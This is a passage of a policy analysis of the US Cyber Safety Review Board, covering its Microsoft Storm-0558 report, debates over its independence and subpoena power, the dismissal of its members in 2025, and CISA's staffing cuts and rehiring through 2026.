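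These grounds are not equally strong. The last is a standard for judging Microsoft rather than evidence about it. The Russian intrusion was outside the scope of the review, and Microsoft had no direct evidence that the compromised laptop led to the theft of the key. Microsoft's errors in handling the key are much stronger evidence. Microsoft described most of them to the board, and any one of several ordinary precautions would have blocked or limited the attack.

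The dispute over Microsoft's public account best shows what a board without legal powers could achieve. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post explaining how the hackers had most probably obtained the key. It wrote that a system had crashed in 2021 and the key had ended up in a crash dump, a file that records the contents of a computer's memory. Someone had then moved the file to a less secure network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account. Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023 but left the post unchanged.

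The board repeatedly asked Microsoft when it would correct its public account of the cause. Microsoft replied that the errors were "not material", and later that explaining its deliberations about an update would reveal legally privileged advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the "near future", and on 12 March it added a correction, eight days before the date on the board's report. The board objected that Microsoft had left customers to judge their own risk in the false belief that it had found the cause. By the time of the report, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

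The board's persistent questions and the prospect of a public report got Microsoft to issue a correction that its customers had not been able to obtain. A subpoena probably would not have achieved more. Lawyers can invoke privilege against a subpoena as well as a voluntary request, and no legal power could have recovered logs that Microsoft had not kept. Silvers and Alperovitch thanked the company for its "full cooperation". But Microsoft had unusual reasons to cooperate, since the US government was both a large customer and a victim, and news of the breach was already public. A company whose failures were still secret would have more to gain by staying silent.

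The board could not compel Microsoft to change, and the wording of its recommendations reflects this. It first said that Microsoft's customers "would benefit" if the chief executive and directors published a plan, with deadlines, for reforming security across the company. It then said that Microsoft "should consider" giving security improvements priority over new features. Twenty of the numbered recommendations appear in the chapter on cloud providers, and others deal with the government's own security rules. The board advised providers to replace keys automatically and often, give customers basic security logs at no extra charge, and correct false statements promptly. It also asked for an unmistakable alert to victims, after Bacon and others had suspected that Microsoft's genuine warnings were fraudulent.

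The board also wanted CISA to check every year which of the recommended practices the big cloud providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including the names of any that refused to answer. This would have put some pressure on companies that ignored the other recommendations. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* recorded that, after the report came out, CISA planned to convene the major providers to develop cloud security practices, which fell well short of an annual public check. Microsoft had made some changes before the report was published. It announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and it had recently stopped selling detailed logs only as a paid extra.

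### The dispute over independence

The Microsoft report is the best evidence that the board could judge independently. In it, the board faulted a company on which the government depends, by name and in plain language. One report does not settle the doubts about the board's independence, though, because those doubts concerned its structure.

Half of the members were serving officials, and under the order they were to assess how agencies had responded to incidents. Officials from CISA and the FBI were therefore reviewing cases in which their own agencies had taken part. Silvers, the chair, worked for the secretary who could choose the board's cases and received its reports. SC Magazine's *DHS establishes review board for cyber incidents affecting the federal government* contrasted the board with the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates air crashes,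 and described the new board as solely an advisory body to CISA.

CISA's position was the most awkward. Its director appointed the board's members and commissioned the first review, and its staff supported the work. The reports are favorable to the agency. The members praised its "innovative response actions" over Log4j, and several of their recommendations would have enlarged its role, including the annual check on cloud providers. CISA may well have deserved the praise, but readers could not be sure that an outside panel would have agreed.

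In October 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board asked for protection from interference, real or perceived, by any federal agency, "to include its own supporting agency", and suggested that its leaders work out further safeguards with DHS's lawyers. It still wanted CISA and DHS to provide its resources. One argument for this arrangement was the access it gave the board. Members received intelligence assessments during the Log4j review, and CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* said the board had "a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President". An outside panel might have been freer to criticise agencies but would have struggled to obtain classified material.

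Including industry members raised a different objection, because the people who understand cloud security best tend to work for, or have founded, companies that compete in it. Adkins worked for Google, a rival of Microsoft in cloud services. She signed the Log4j report as deputy chair, but Alperovitch signed the Microsoft report in that role, most likely because Adkins had stood aside over a conflict of interest. Alperovitch's history raised the same concern, since CrowdStrike, where he had been chief technology officer, competes with Microsoft in security software.

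Recusal also could not keep evidence from Microsoft's competitors out of the review. The board's finding that other providers had better controls drew on what Google, Amazon and Oracle told it about their own systems. Google also supplied part of the evidence linking Storm-0558 to a 2009 hacking campaign, and the board used that link to argue that Microsoft had had years of warning. A sceptic could say that Microsoft's rivals helped set the standard by which the board judged it.

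The reply is that the main findings do not depend on the rivals. Microsoft itself explained how it had stopped replacing keys, and the State Department's detection of the intrusion is on record. The board also noted that at least one major provider already used each practice it recommended, so these were feasible whatever the motives of the companies describing them. This reply is fair on the technical points but weaker on the verdict about culture, which required comparing companies and judging how much weight to give that comparison.

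Outsiders could check only part of the board's work. The board listed those who took part in its reviews, but it marked many of the sources in the Microsoft report as "Anonymized", and its exemption from the general law on advisory committees kept its deliberations private. Members had agreed on procedures for conflicts of interest from the start, but without public records of who had stood aside from which decisions, outsiders had to trust that the procedures worked. However, companies would probably have shared less about their security with a board that met in public.

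Because the board depended on voluntary cooperation, it also had a reason to be gentle. In 2022 Silvers and Adkins had attributed industry's willingness to help partly to an understanding that the board was "not focused on assigning blame". Two years later the board assigned no legal fault to Microsoft, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company had been "blamed", which is probably how most readers took it. Other companies may have concluded from Microsoft's experience that they could survive a review, or that they should decline the next invitation. The board had already prepared for refusals by attaching to its October 2022 report a draft bill that would give it limited subpoena power, which it expected to use rarely.

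## 2023 to 2025: the bid to write the board into law and the dismissal of its members

DHS turned the board's October 2022 draft into a bill, sent it to Congress in March 2023 and published it in April. Writing the board into law was also a goal of Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy (MeriTalk, *Witnesses Want Cyber Safety Review Board Independent, More Transparent*). Mayorkas asked for the law at a Senate budget hearing on 19 April (Mitchell, 2023, *Mayorkas urges authorization of Cyber Safety Review Board*). Silvers, the board's chair, told a conference that DHS wanted secure funding and the power to make hacked organisations answer honestly (The Record, *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*).

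### What DHS asked for

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) kept most of the existing structure. The secretary "shall establish" the board inside DHS and appoint up to 20 members, with officials and outsiders in nearly equal numbers. The main structural change would let the board open a review by a vote of two-thirds of its members, instead of waiting for the secretary or the president. The secretary would also have to assign permanent staff to the board. Silvers had named funding as an aim, but the bill does not authorize any money.

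The new legal power was the subpoena, which DHS surrounded with conditions:

1. The chair, always a federal official, would first ask a company or person for documents or testimony.
2. If the response was deficient, the federal members would vote on a subpoena, and two-thirds of those voting would have to agree. Outside members could recommend a subpoena but could not take part in the deliberation or the vote.
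3. Before voting, the federal members would consider whether they could get the material another way, whether the recipient had had enough time, how much the review needed it, and whether a subpoena would affect a regulatory, criminal, intelligence or diplomatic effort.
4. If the recipient still refused, the chair could ask the attorney general to sue, and a court could punish further refusal as contempt.

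DHS's proposal also gave companies a reason to cooperate before the board issued a subpoena. Material a company handed over voluntarily would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, regulators could not base enforcement on it alone, and litigants could not use it in most lawsuits. Subpoenaed material would not automatically get any of these protections, so a company that held out could end up worse off.

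The subpoena power would not have applied to government bodies, so in another case like the Microsoft intrusion, the board could have compelled the company to produce records but not the State or Commerce Departments. Outside members would have served two-year terms, but the bill did not stop the secretary from dismissing them early.

### The hearing of January 2024

On 17 January 2024 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Peters, held a hearing on the board. The hearing record, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), lists three witnesses, none of them from DHS or the board. All three thought the board could be useful but wanted it to change.

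Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company for small businesses, made the most sweeping criticism. She wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators, because the board's 15 members all had other jobs. If air-crash investigations worked the same way, she argued, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive would run them. She also thought the board's first two reports had reached simple, consensus conclusions. The Microsoft report, published less than three months after her criticism, was much more detailed and critical, which weakened her complaint about the reports more than her complaint about the members' other jobs.

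Wheeler supported subpoena power for an independent board but not for the existing one. She said industry members could use it against competitors and officials could use it as a back door to regulation. DHS had tried to meet the first concern by excluding outside members from subpoena votes. John Miller, of a trade association representing 80 technology companies, replied that the appearance of a conflict would remain if the board demanded documents from its members' competitors.

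Miller also thought it was too early to know what information the government would lack without subpoenas, because CISA was still writing the rules for the incident reports that Congress had made mandatory in March 2022. He feared that subpoenas would put CISA in an adversarial position with companies whose goodwill it depends on. He wanted any law to keep everything the board collected out of lawsuits and enforcement, including subpoenaed material, which DHS had not offered to protect.

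Trey Herr, a cybersecurity researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, disagreed with Miller about subpoenas. He compared the mandatory incident reports to the labels on folders and the board's work to the folders' contents. This is a good answer to Miller's point about timing. CISA might have learned from an early incident report that hackers had forged Microsoft's tokens, but the report probably would not have explained why the company had stopped replacing its keys.

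Herr argued that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would be too detached from the technology to understand it. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to stand aside. Miller's member companies disagreed about whether industry should have seats. Some valued the knowledge security firms would bring, and others worried that the few firms with seats would be biased.

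The witnesses also disagreed with the department about security clearances, which DHS's bill would have required outside members to hold. Wheeler opposed the requirement because it would shrink the pool of investigators and because small businesses need practical instructions rather than intelligence. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that a board could investigate attacks involving national defence without seeing classified information.

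Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government entities that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked why the board deserved its own law. Herr answered that the board looked for causes without assigning fault, could choose cases without regard to politics or profit, and could return to old failures that others had moved on from. The freedom to choose cases was something he hoped for, since the secretary and the president still controlled which cases the board took. Miller said the Lapsus$ report had repeated advice others had already given. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the 2021 order and later sat on the board, similarly wrote in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) that industry already knew Lapsus$ well and the government had no special insight to add.

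### Why no law followed

That Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing a law on the board. There is no single documented reason, but the hearing suggests some possible reasons.

Unlike the CISA Act, the board's bill included a new power to subpoena private companies, and a large trade association opposed it. The power also troubled supporters of the board such as Wheeler, who would not have given it to the existing members. In the House, Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, had pressed CISA's director for details of the subpoena request (Mitchell, 2023, *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request*). The Washington Times (2024) reported many open questions about how much authority to give investigators who worked full-time for companies.

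DHS could have asked for a simpler law that made the board permanent without subpoena power. Such a bill would probably have met less resistance, but the board would have gone without the power it had requested. There was also little urgency, because the board was already producing reports under the executive order. Blumenthal asked whether an order could secure the board's independence, since legislation was "often so difficult to achieve". Miller preferred a law because Congress holds hearings, while an administration writes an order largely out of public view. Before the dismissals, the Atlantic Council argued that such a body needed insulation from "government turnover".

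### The Salt Typhoon review

The Salt Typhoon hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. MeriTalk reported that their targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and associates of Kamala Harris. The board launched its review in late 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Greene, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and a board member, writes that early in the review companies, including victims, feared CISA would pass on to the board what they told its incident responders. From late autumn until he left on 20 January 2025, he spent considerable time assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable talking to agencies that prosecute crimes and gather intelligence than to CISA, whose only mission is defence.

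Greene blames the board's design and says its creators' biggest mistake was perhaps failing to separate it clearly from CISA. The board was damaging trust in CISA even without subpoenas, which supports part of what Miller had told the Senate a year earlier. Greene now thinks the board should not start a review while an intrusion is still under way, because the review distracts the people trying to stop the intrusion. He considers Salt Typhoon a suitable subject if the timing is right.

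### January 2025, step by step

Chris Krebs, the CISA director whom Trump had fired in 2020, later joined the board. He resigned on 18 January 2025, two days before Trump's inauguration, his spokesperson told The Record. Some coverage missed the resignation. *Trump Fires Cyber Safety Board Investigating Salt Typhoon Hackers* (Bracken, 2025) opened with the claim that Trump had let Krebs go for a second time. It is not clear how many other members resigned before the dismissals.

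On Monday 20 January, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, stepped down, and Huffman, the acting secretary, issued his memo immediately ending all current memberships of DHS advisory committees. He attributed the decision to a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and prioritizing national security. Future committee work, he wrote, would focus only on the department's mission and strategic priorities. He invited the outgoing members to reapply.

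TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* quoted an unnamed senior DHS official who gave a more political explanation, saying the department would no longer tolerate advisory committees that pushed agendas meant to undermine national security, constitutional rights or "the President's agenda". Both explanations covered every committee, so neither was a finding about the board's work.

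Huffman dismissed the board's members without changing its legal basis or needing a vote in Congress. His memo took members who worked for the FBI and other agencies off the board but did not affect their government jobs. The Salt Typhoon review stopped because nobody was left to conduct it, though no order formally cancelled it.

### Whether the order and the charter survived

Trump could have removed the board's legal basis on 6 June 2025, when he signed the order that the White House published as *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. The order cut parts of Biden's January 2025 order on cybersecurity and amended a 2015 order on sanctions against hackers, but it did not change section 5 of Biden's 2021 order, which provides for the board. The drafters presumably knew about the 2021 order, because they deleted a sentence describing it from the January 2025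 order.

In September 2025 Greene confirmed that the 2021 order remained in place, and took this as a sign that the board might return. Hanson's November 2026 article also describes the board as vacant, not abolished.

The secretary also has to renew the board's charter every two years. If those periods run from September 2021, an extension in 2023 would have expired in September 2025, within days of Greene's article. It is unclear whether DHS extended the charter again. If it lapsed, the secretary could issue a new one under the same order without going to Congress, so a lapse would add paperwork but would not prevent the board's revival.

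### Two other panels under the same memo

CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee is the best available comparison because the same memo dismissed its members, even though Congress had required the committee by law. It advised CISA's director, and it overlapped with the board in subject but not in function. The director could appoint up to 35 people for renewable two-year terms (CISA, 2024). Easterly had appointed 23, including Suzanne Spaulding, who had tried to reorganise CISA's predecessor in 2015. In 2023 the committee and its subcommittees held 91 meetings and sent Easterly 135 recommendations.

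The statute did not protect any of these members from dismissal. It is uncertain whether DHS has since refilled the committee, and CISA's factsheet predates the dismissals. Mark Montgomery, former director of a congressionally chartered commission on cybersecurity, told The Record that he was less worried about the disruption to the committee than about the disruption to the board. He thought that losing the board's outside experts could have an "operational impact".

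A statutory basis may have mattered more at the next stage, when DHS chose which committees to terminate. On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered officials to identify unnecessary government bodies and advisory committees, and on 12 March DHS responded with a list of "discretionary" committees to terminate. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* lists eight, including panels on privacy, tribal affairs and science. Seven of them also appear in the table Peters attached to his January 2025 letter. Of those seven, five rested on the department's own authority, one rested on a presidential order, and one was the science committee that DHS had revived after its statutory end date. None of the 20 committees that Congress had created was on the DHS list.

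The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised DHS on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, was the one that rested on a presidential order. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that it had already lost its members in January. Trump had revoked the order behind it on the day of the memo.

| Panel | Created by | Memo of 20 January 2025 | Termination list of 12 March 2025 | What followed |
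|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Lost all remaining members | Not listed | Trump left the order in place, and DHS had announced no new members by late November 2026 |
| CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee | Statute | Lost all members | Not listed | Unclear whether DHS appointed new members |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Executive order | Lost all members | Listed | Trump had already revoked the order |

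No statute required officials to leave the Cyber Safety Review Board off the list, so they probably chose to. In February Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy secretary, had told senators that DHS planned to reinstate the board "at the right time", which would explain the choice.

The DHS bill of 2023 would probably not have prevented the dismissals on 20 January, because Huffman could have dismissed the members under that text too. But Congress would have required the secretary to establish a board, so leaving it empty for nearly two years would have been much harder to defend as a matter of discretion.

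### The case for the dismissals

The administration's strongest argument is that a new president has the right to choose his own advisers. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said that the new leadership should have the chance to decide the board's future. That could mean appointing new members, reviewing the structure, or deciding that another body would do the job better. Brian Harrell, a former DHS official, told The Record that most committees are political and that the administration needed "ideological synergies". Annie Fixler, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, called such turnover fairly standard when administrations change. Peters conceded in his letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that every president has a right to his own advisers, but he objected that DHS had dismissed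 the members without replacements ready.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disputed that such turnover was normal. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he recalled joining the department's science committee in George W. Bush's second term and serving into Barack Obama's second. DHS had asked members for their political affiliation only to show that the panel was balanced, and they could decline to answer. He expected the new committees to tell Trump what he wanted to hear. His experience covers only two committees, but it shows that members were not always dismissed when the presidency changed parties.

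The argument about waste is weaker. Neither Huffman nor the DHS official publicly identified any misuse of money by the Cyber Safety Review Board, and a panel that relied on part-time members and borrowed staff was unlikely to yield large savings. A president is entitled to choose his own advisers, but the administration had gone 22 months without announcing any, which weakened both the argument about advisers and the invitation to reapply.

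### What the investigation lost

Critics focused on the Salt Typhoon review. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the dismissals an attempt to stack the board with loyalists and said this might delay its work. Fixler had accepted the turnover as normal but regretted anything that reduced the board's ability to complete a timely review.

The loss was real but smaller than some of the protests implied. A dismissed member told Axios that the review was still in its early stages, so DHS did not stop a nearly finished report. The companies' distrust of CISA might also have limited what the board could learn. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board in spring 2024, told Axios that successors could not simply resume the work from the interview notes, because in her experience a member had to be in the room to understand the answers well enough to write a report. The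 dismissed member added that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, and much of that experience left with the members.

House Republicans still wanted answers about the intrusions. In March 2025 Green and two subcommittee chairmen asked Noem for documents on the government's response to Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group. In June Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, asked DHS for a briefing on CISA's responsibilities for the communications sector, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Requests DHS Briefing on CISA's Role as SRMA* (2025). These requests could produce useful information, but the department would be reporting on its own performance and had no duty to publish what it told Congress.

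### Attempts to bring the board back

Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, made the first public call for a different board two days after the memo. At a House hearing on 22 January 2025, she asked Congress to write the board into law and make it independent of DHS. Peters's letter followed on 29 January, and Edgar made his promise in February.

In mid-March Garbarino asked Noem to review the board's structure before appointing new members. His letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025) quotes at length, is the most developed Republican criticism of the board. He argued that part-time members could not set aside their employers' interests, and that companies might "curry favor" with CISA's director to win a seat and investigate competitors. He also argued that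 companies might stop cooperating because neither Congress nor the public could see how DHS chose members or when members recused themselves. He wanted DHS to publish its criteria for selecting incidents, and he cited the lack of a SolarWinds review as evidence that it had none. He opposed giving the board subpoena power while these concerns remained.

Much of this matches what Wheeler and Miller had told the Senate. It is an argument for rebuilding the board, and Garbarino wrote of a review "prior to its reconstitution". That argument did not require DHS to leave the seats empty during the review.

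The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner released the 29 May letter in which the four Democratic senators asked Noem to restore the board. The senators pointed out that Trump's own director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had recently cited the board's Microsoft report at a Senate hearing. They also credited the board with work on SolarWinds, which it had never reviewed, so Garbarino was right on that point. DHS did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter.

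Greene published his own plan on 16 September 2025. He wanted the administration to appoint new members and move the board's support staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. The board would review only specific incidents with serious effects, and could add temporary voting members when others had to recuse themselves. Between reviews, its staff would track whether anyone had carried out its recommendations. As an example of what a board could achieve, he cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who responded to the 2024 report by telling all employees to put security ahead of any conflicting priority.

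The administration could do most of this by amending the order and the charter. Greene also asked it to give the board a limited power to compel cooperation, which would need an act of Congress if it included subpoenaing private companies. Nobody in the administration is known to have taken up the plan. In 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to create a successor by statute.

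## 2025 and 2026: what the 2018 law protected at CISA and what it did not

CISA went through the same change of administration as the review board and kept its legal basis, but it lost about a third of its employees. It had about 3,300 in January 2025, and the latest count available in June 2026 was 2,389, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin: DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation* (2026). The number may have fallen further since. In November 2026 Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, told constituents that CISA had gone from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin could not give a headcount when Walkinshaw asked for one at a hearing that week, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026).

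### Posts requested, funded and filled

Accounts of the cuts often confuse the number of posts the administration asked Congress to fund, the number Congress funded, and the number of people working at CISA.

In May 2025 the administration proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 in fiscal 2026, a 29 percent reduction (Federal News Network, 2025). Counted in full-time employees, the plan was a cut from 3,292 to 2,324, also 29 percent (Defense One, 2025). Total funding would have fallen by about $495 million.

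Congress agreed to a little over half of the requested funding cut. In January 2026 negotiators settled on $2.6 billion for the agency, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats put at $268 million below the previous year and $227 million above the request. DHS funding then lapsed for 76 days, but the amount Congress finally enacted was also about $2.6 billion, according to a MeriTalk comparison from November. Mullin said the fiscal 2026 budget could support up to 3,400 employees, though he thought CISA might need fewer, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

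By June 2026, CISA employed about 1,000 fewer people than its budget could have supported. Its 2,389 employees were fewer than the 2,649 positions in the administration's request and close to the administration's target of 2,324 full-time employees. CISA was about the size DHS wanted, even though Congress had refused to enact the request in full.

| What the number counts | Number | When, and who gave it |
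|---|---|---|
| Funded positions, fiscal 2025 | 3,732 | May 2025, budget documents |
| People employed | about 3,300 | January 2025, MeriTalk |
| Positions requested for fiscal 2026 | 2,649 | May 2025, budget documents |
| People the fiscal 2026 budget could support | up to 3,400 | 2026, Mullin |
| People employed | 2,389 | Latest count available in June 2026, MeriTalk |
| People needed | 2,800 | June 2026, Mullin |
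| People employed | roughly 2,200 | November 2026, Walkinshaw |

### How the staff left

Dismissal was one of several methods DHS used to cut CISA's staff, but not the main one. By 14 February 2025 CISA had cut more than 130 positions, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Trump Nominates Sean Plankey to Head Cyber Agency CISA* (2025). The early dismissals included probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Some of those dismissed belonged to CISA's red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses, according to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the White House's cost-cutting initiative.

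Many more people left through buyouts. About 600 employees accepted the second offer from DHS, and by June 2025 roughly 1,000 people had left. Nearly all of the agency's senior officials had gone, according to an internal memo cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. DHS also reportedly reassigned some CISA staff to immigration enforcement. MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reported that others resigned during the 76-day funding lapse in 2026.

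The 2018 Act gave opponents little to use against these changes, because Congress had not set a minimum size for the agency or, as it had for FEMA, guaranteed its capability. Buyouts are voluntary and close no units, and when a secretary moves an analyst to immigration work, the analyst's division remains in place. Most divisions were still working, though with fewer people, so it was hard to identify a duty that CISA had stopped performing.

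In 2026 Congress tried to fill this gap through the budget. In the explanatory statement for the DHS spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, negotiators wrote that CISA must not cut staff so far that it "lacks sufficient staff to effectively carry out its statutory missions". They also told CISA to keep at least ten regional offices and at least one cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory, and set aside $20 million for hiring, split equally among five areas, including threat hunting.

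This instruction has limited force because it appears in an explanatory statement, which accompanies an appropriation act but is not normally part of the law. Agencies tend to comply anyway because the same committees write the next year's budget. The instruction covers one fiscal year. Negotiators wrote it after a third of the staff had left, and they did not define "sufficient." The rules on regional offices and advisers are easier to enforce because anyone can count the offices and advisers.

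### What stopped and what continued

Election security was the clearest loss. In 2025 the administration ended support for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which election offices share warnings about threats. IBTimes UK, citing Axios, reported that CISA also largely stopped helping state and local election officials. Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reported that many state and local election offices struggled afterwards.

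None of the director's eleven duties under the 2018 Act mentions elections. CISA's election work fell under the general duty to protect critical infrastructure, which leaves the director wide discretion over whom to help and how. An official could therefore end the election programme and still claim to be carrying out that duty. The 2026 negotiators responded by setting aside $39.6 million for election security, including money for the centre. It is unclear how much of the support has returned, and House Democrats were still asking CISA in June 2026 what election work it was doing.

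The three divisions that Congress named in the Act, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, have survived. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in September acting director Nick Andersen included them among the priorities for new staff. Other parts of the agency were more exposed. The 2026 request singled out two areas for cuts, cyber training and stakeholder engagement, which builds relations with outside partners. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that CISA had shut entire divisions.

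CISA also still runs Einstein, which detects intrusions into government networks, and Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which helps agencies monitor their own systems. In June 2026 Andersen praised both and announced a new binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must follow. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that the directive requires agencies to repair software flaws according to risk instead of applying every patch as fast as possible. In August 2025 CISA joined the NSA and the FBI in publishing a warning about Salt Typhoon, the subject of the review that the Cyber Safety Review Board had to abandon. The warning described to companies what the hackers were doing, whereas the board would have tried to explain why the telephone companies had been so easy to enter.

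The work that continued matches the Act's most concrete duties, but the administration also wanted CISA to do that work, so the statute may not be why it continued. The surviving programmes may also be running less well than before. A former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less".

### Twenty-two months of acting directors

Jen Easterly stepped down as director on 20 January 2025, and CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since. Bridget Bean ran the agency as acting director until May 2025, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump nominó al jefe de seguridad de Palantir* (2026). Madhu Gottumukkala, who arrived that month as deputy director, then became acting director. In February 2026 DHS moved him to a strategy post at headquarters after what Infobae, citing Nextgov, described as a series of incidents, and Andersen replaced him.

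Trump had nominated Sean Plankey, a former Coast Guard officer, to run CISA in March 2025. The nomination stalled for more than a year for reasons that had little to do with his fitness for the job. Republican Senator Rick Scott of Florida reportedly blocked it after DHS cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. Ron Wyden placed a separate hold because he wanted CISA to publish a report on telecommunications security. The White House withdrew the nomination on 27 April 2026.

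On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of Palantir to head CISA. By then Andersen was nearing the federal limit on how long an official can serve in an acting role. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* noted that sending the Senate a nominee could pause that limit. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again, to a Senate with a Democratic majority.

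The 2018 Act requires a Senate-confirmed director but sets no deadline for nominating one. The agency kept working during the vacancy, and Andersen has earned respect in both parties, according to a Cybersecurity Dive report republished by TechCentral.ie as *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. But the vacancy affected the rebuilding, because Mullin told Congress that his 12-month hiring plan would start when a director was confirmed.

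### The administration's reasons and the reply

The administration has given two main reasons for shrinking CISA. The first is that restructuring would return the agency to its core responsibilities, chiefly defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Concern about the agency's range of work predates Trump's presidency. In 2015, a Democrat asked whether CISA's predecessor had a single mission. Supporters of the DOGE cuts also argued that the cuts were removing inefficiency across the government.

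The second reason is that Republicans accused CISA of censorship because it had tracked false information in earlier years and flagged it to social media companies. The fiscal 2027 request aimed its cuts at election security, misinformation and outside engagement, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). Under Biden, CISA had denied ever running censorship programmes and said it had ended its programmes on misinformation.

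Even someone who accepts the censorship complaint could object that the cuts reached much further than the work in question, since a centre that warns election offices about hackers is not policing speech. The argument about focus is also hard to reconcile with the use of buyouts, because staff choose whether to accept them, and those most likely to accept often have good offers elsewhere. Red team members were among the first to go, although they do the kind of technical defence that the administration wanted to keep.

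Critics also argued that the losses were dangerous. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, told lawmakers in March 2025 that the wider cull of federal workers would have a "devastating" effect on national security. Gary Peters accused the administration of "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership". These are predictions and judgements, and no public evidence ties a particular breach to a missing CISA employee. Mullin told the November hearing that the agency had "not missed a mission". Walkinshaw asked why it then needed hundreds more people. The agency's work may have grown, but in June Mullin had already said that CISA needed 2,800 people to meet its mission, several hundred more than it had.

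### Hiring again

The reversal began in the first half of 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gave CISA new tasks, including helping to decide which AI models need government scrutiny. The following week Andersen said CISA was hiring 329 people and expected to make about 180 job offers by the end of the month. On 25 June Mullin told a House subcommittee that he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people, which would take about a year, perhaps longer. He did not intend to restore every lost post.

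Hiring was slow at first. In September about 250 recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to mission-critical jobs, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived limits on its hiring. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) noted that the White House did not explain how this would affect CISA's total staff. If Walkinshaw's figure of 2,200 is right and includes the first 200, another 400 would bring CISA to about 2,600, provided nobody else left. That is about 700 fewer than in January 2025.

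The administration has been hiring people while asking Congress to remove posts. Its fiscal 2027 budget request, published in April, would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. The budget summary lists a cut of $707 million, but the appendix lists about $360 million, according to ASIS International.

Senate appropriators have supported the hiring. On 12 November they proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, some $77 million more than in 2026, with over $60 million for recruiting staff to critical positions. They repeated the minimums for regional offices and state advisers. The staffing terms are in an explanatory statement, which was also the weakness of the previous year's instructions, and Congress still has to pass the bill.

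House Democrats tried another approach in September, when Walkinshaw, Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez introduced the CISA Force Structure Assessment Act. The bill would order the agency to review whether it has the people, training and certifications it needs for work including protecting federal networks, supporting states, threat hunting, incident response, and addressing the risks from AI and quantum computing. Starks (2026) pointed out in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that the military does this kind of assessment more often than civilian agencies do. The bill would not set a minimum number of staff, and CISA would be judging itself. But Congress would get an official estimate of the agency's needs, and a later secretary who cut below that estimate would have to explain why.

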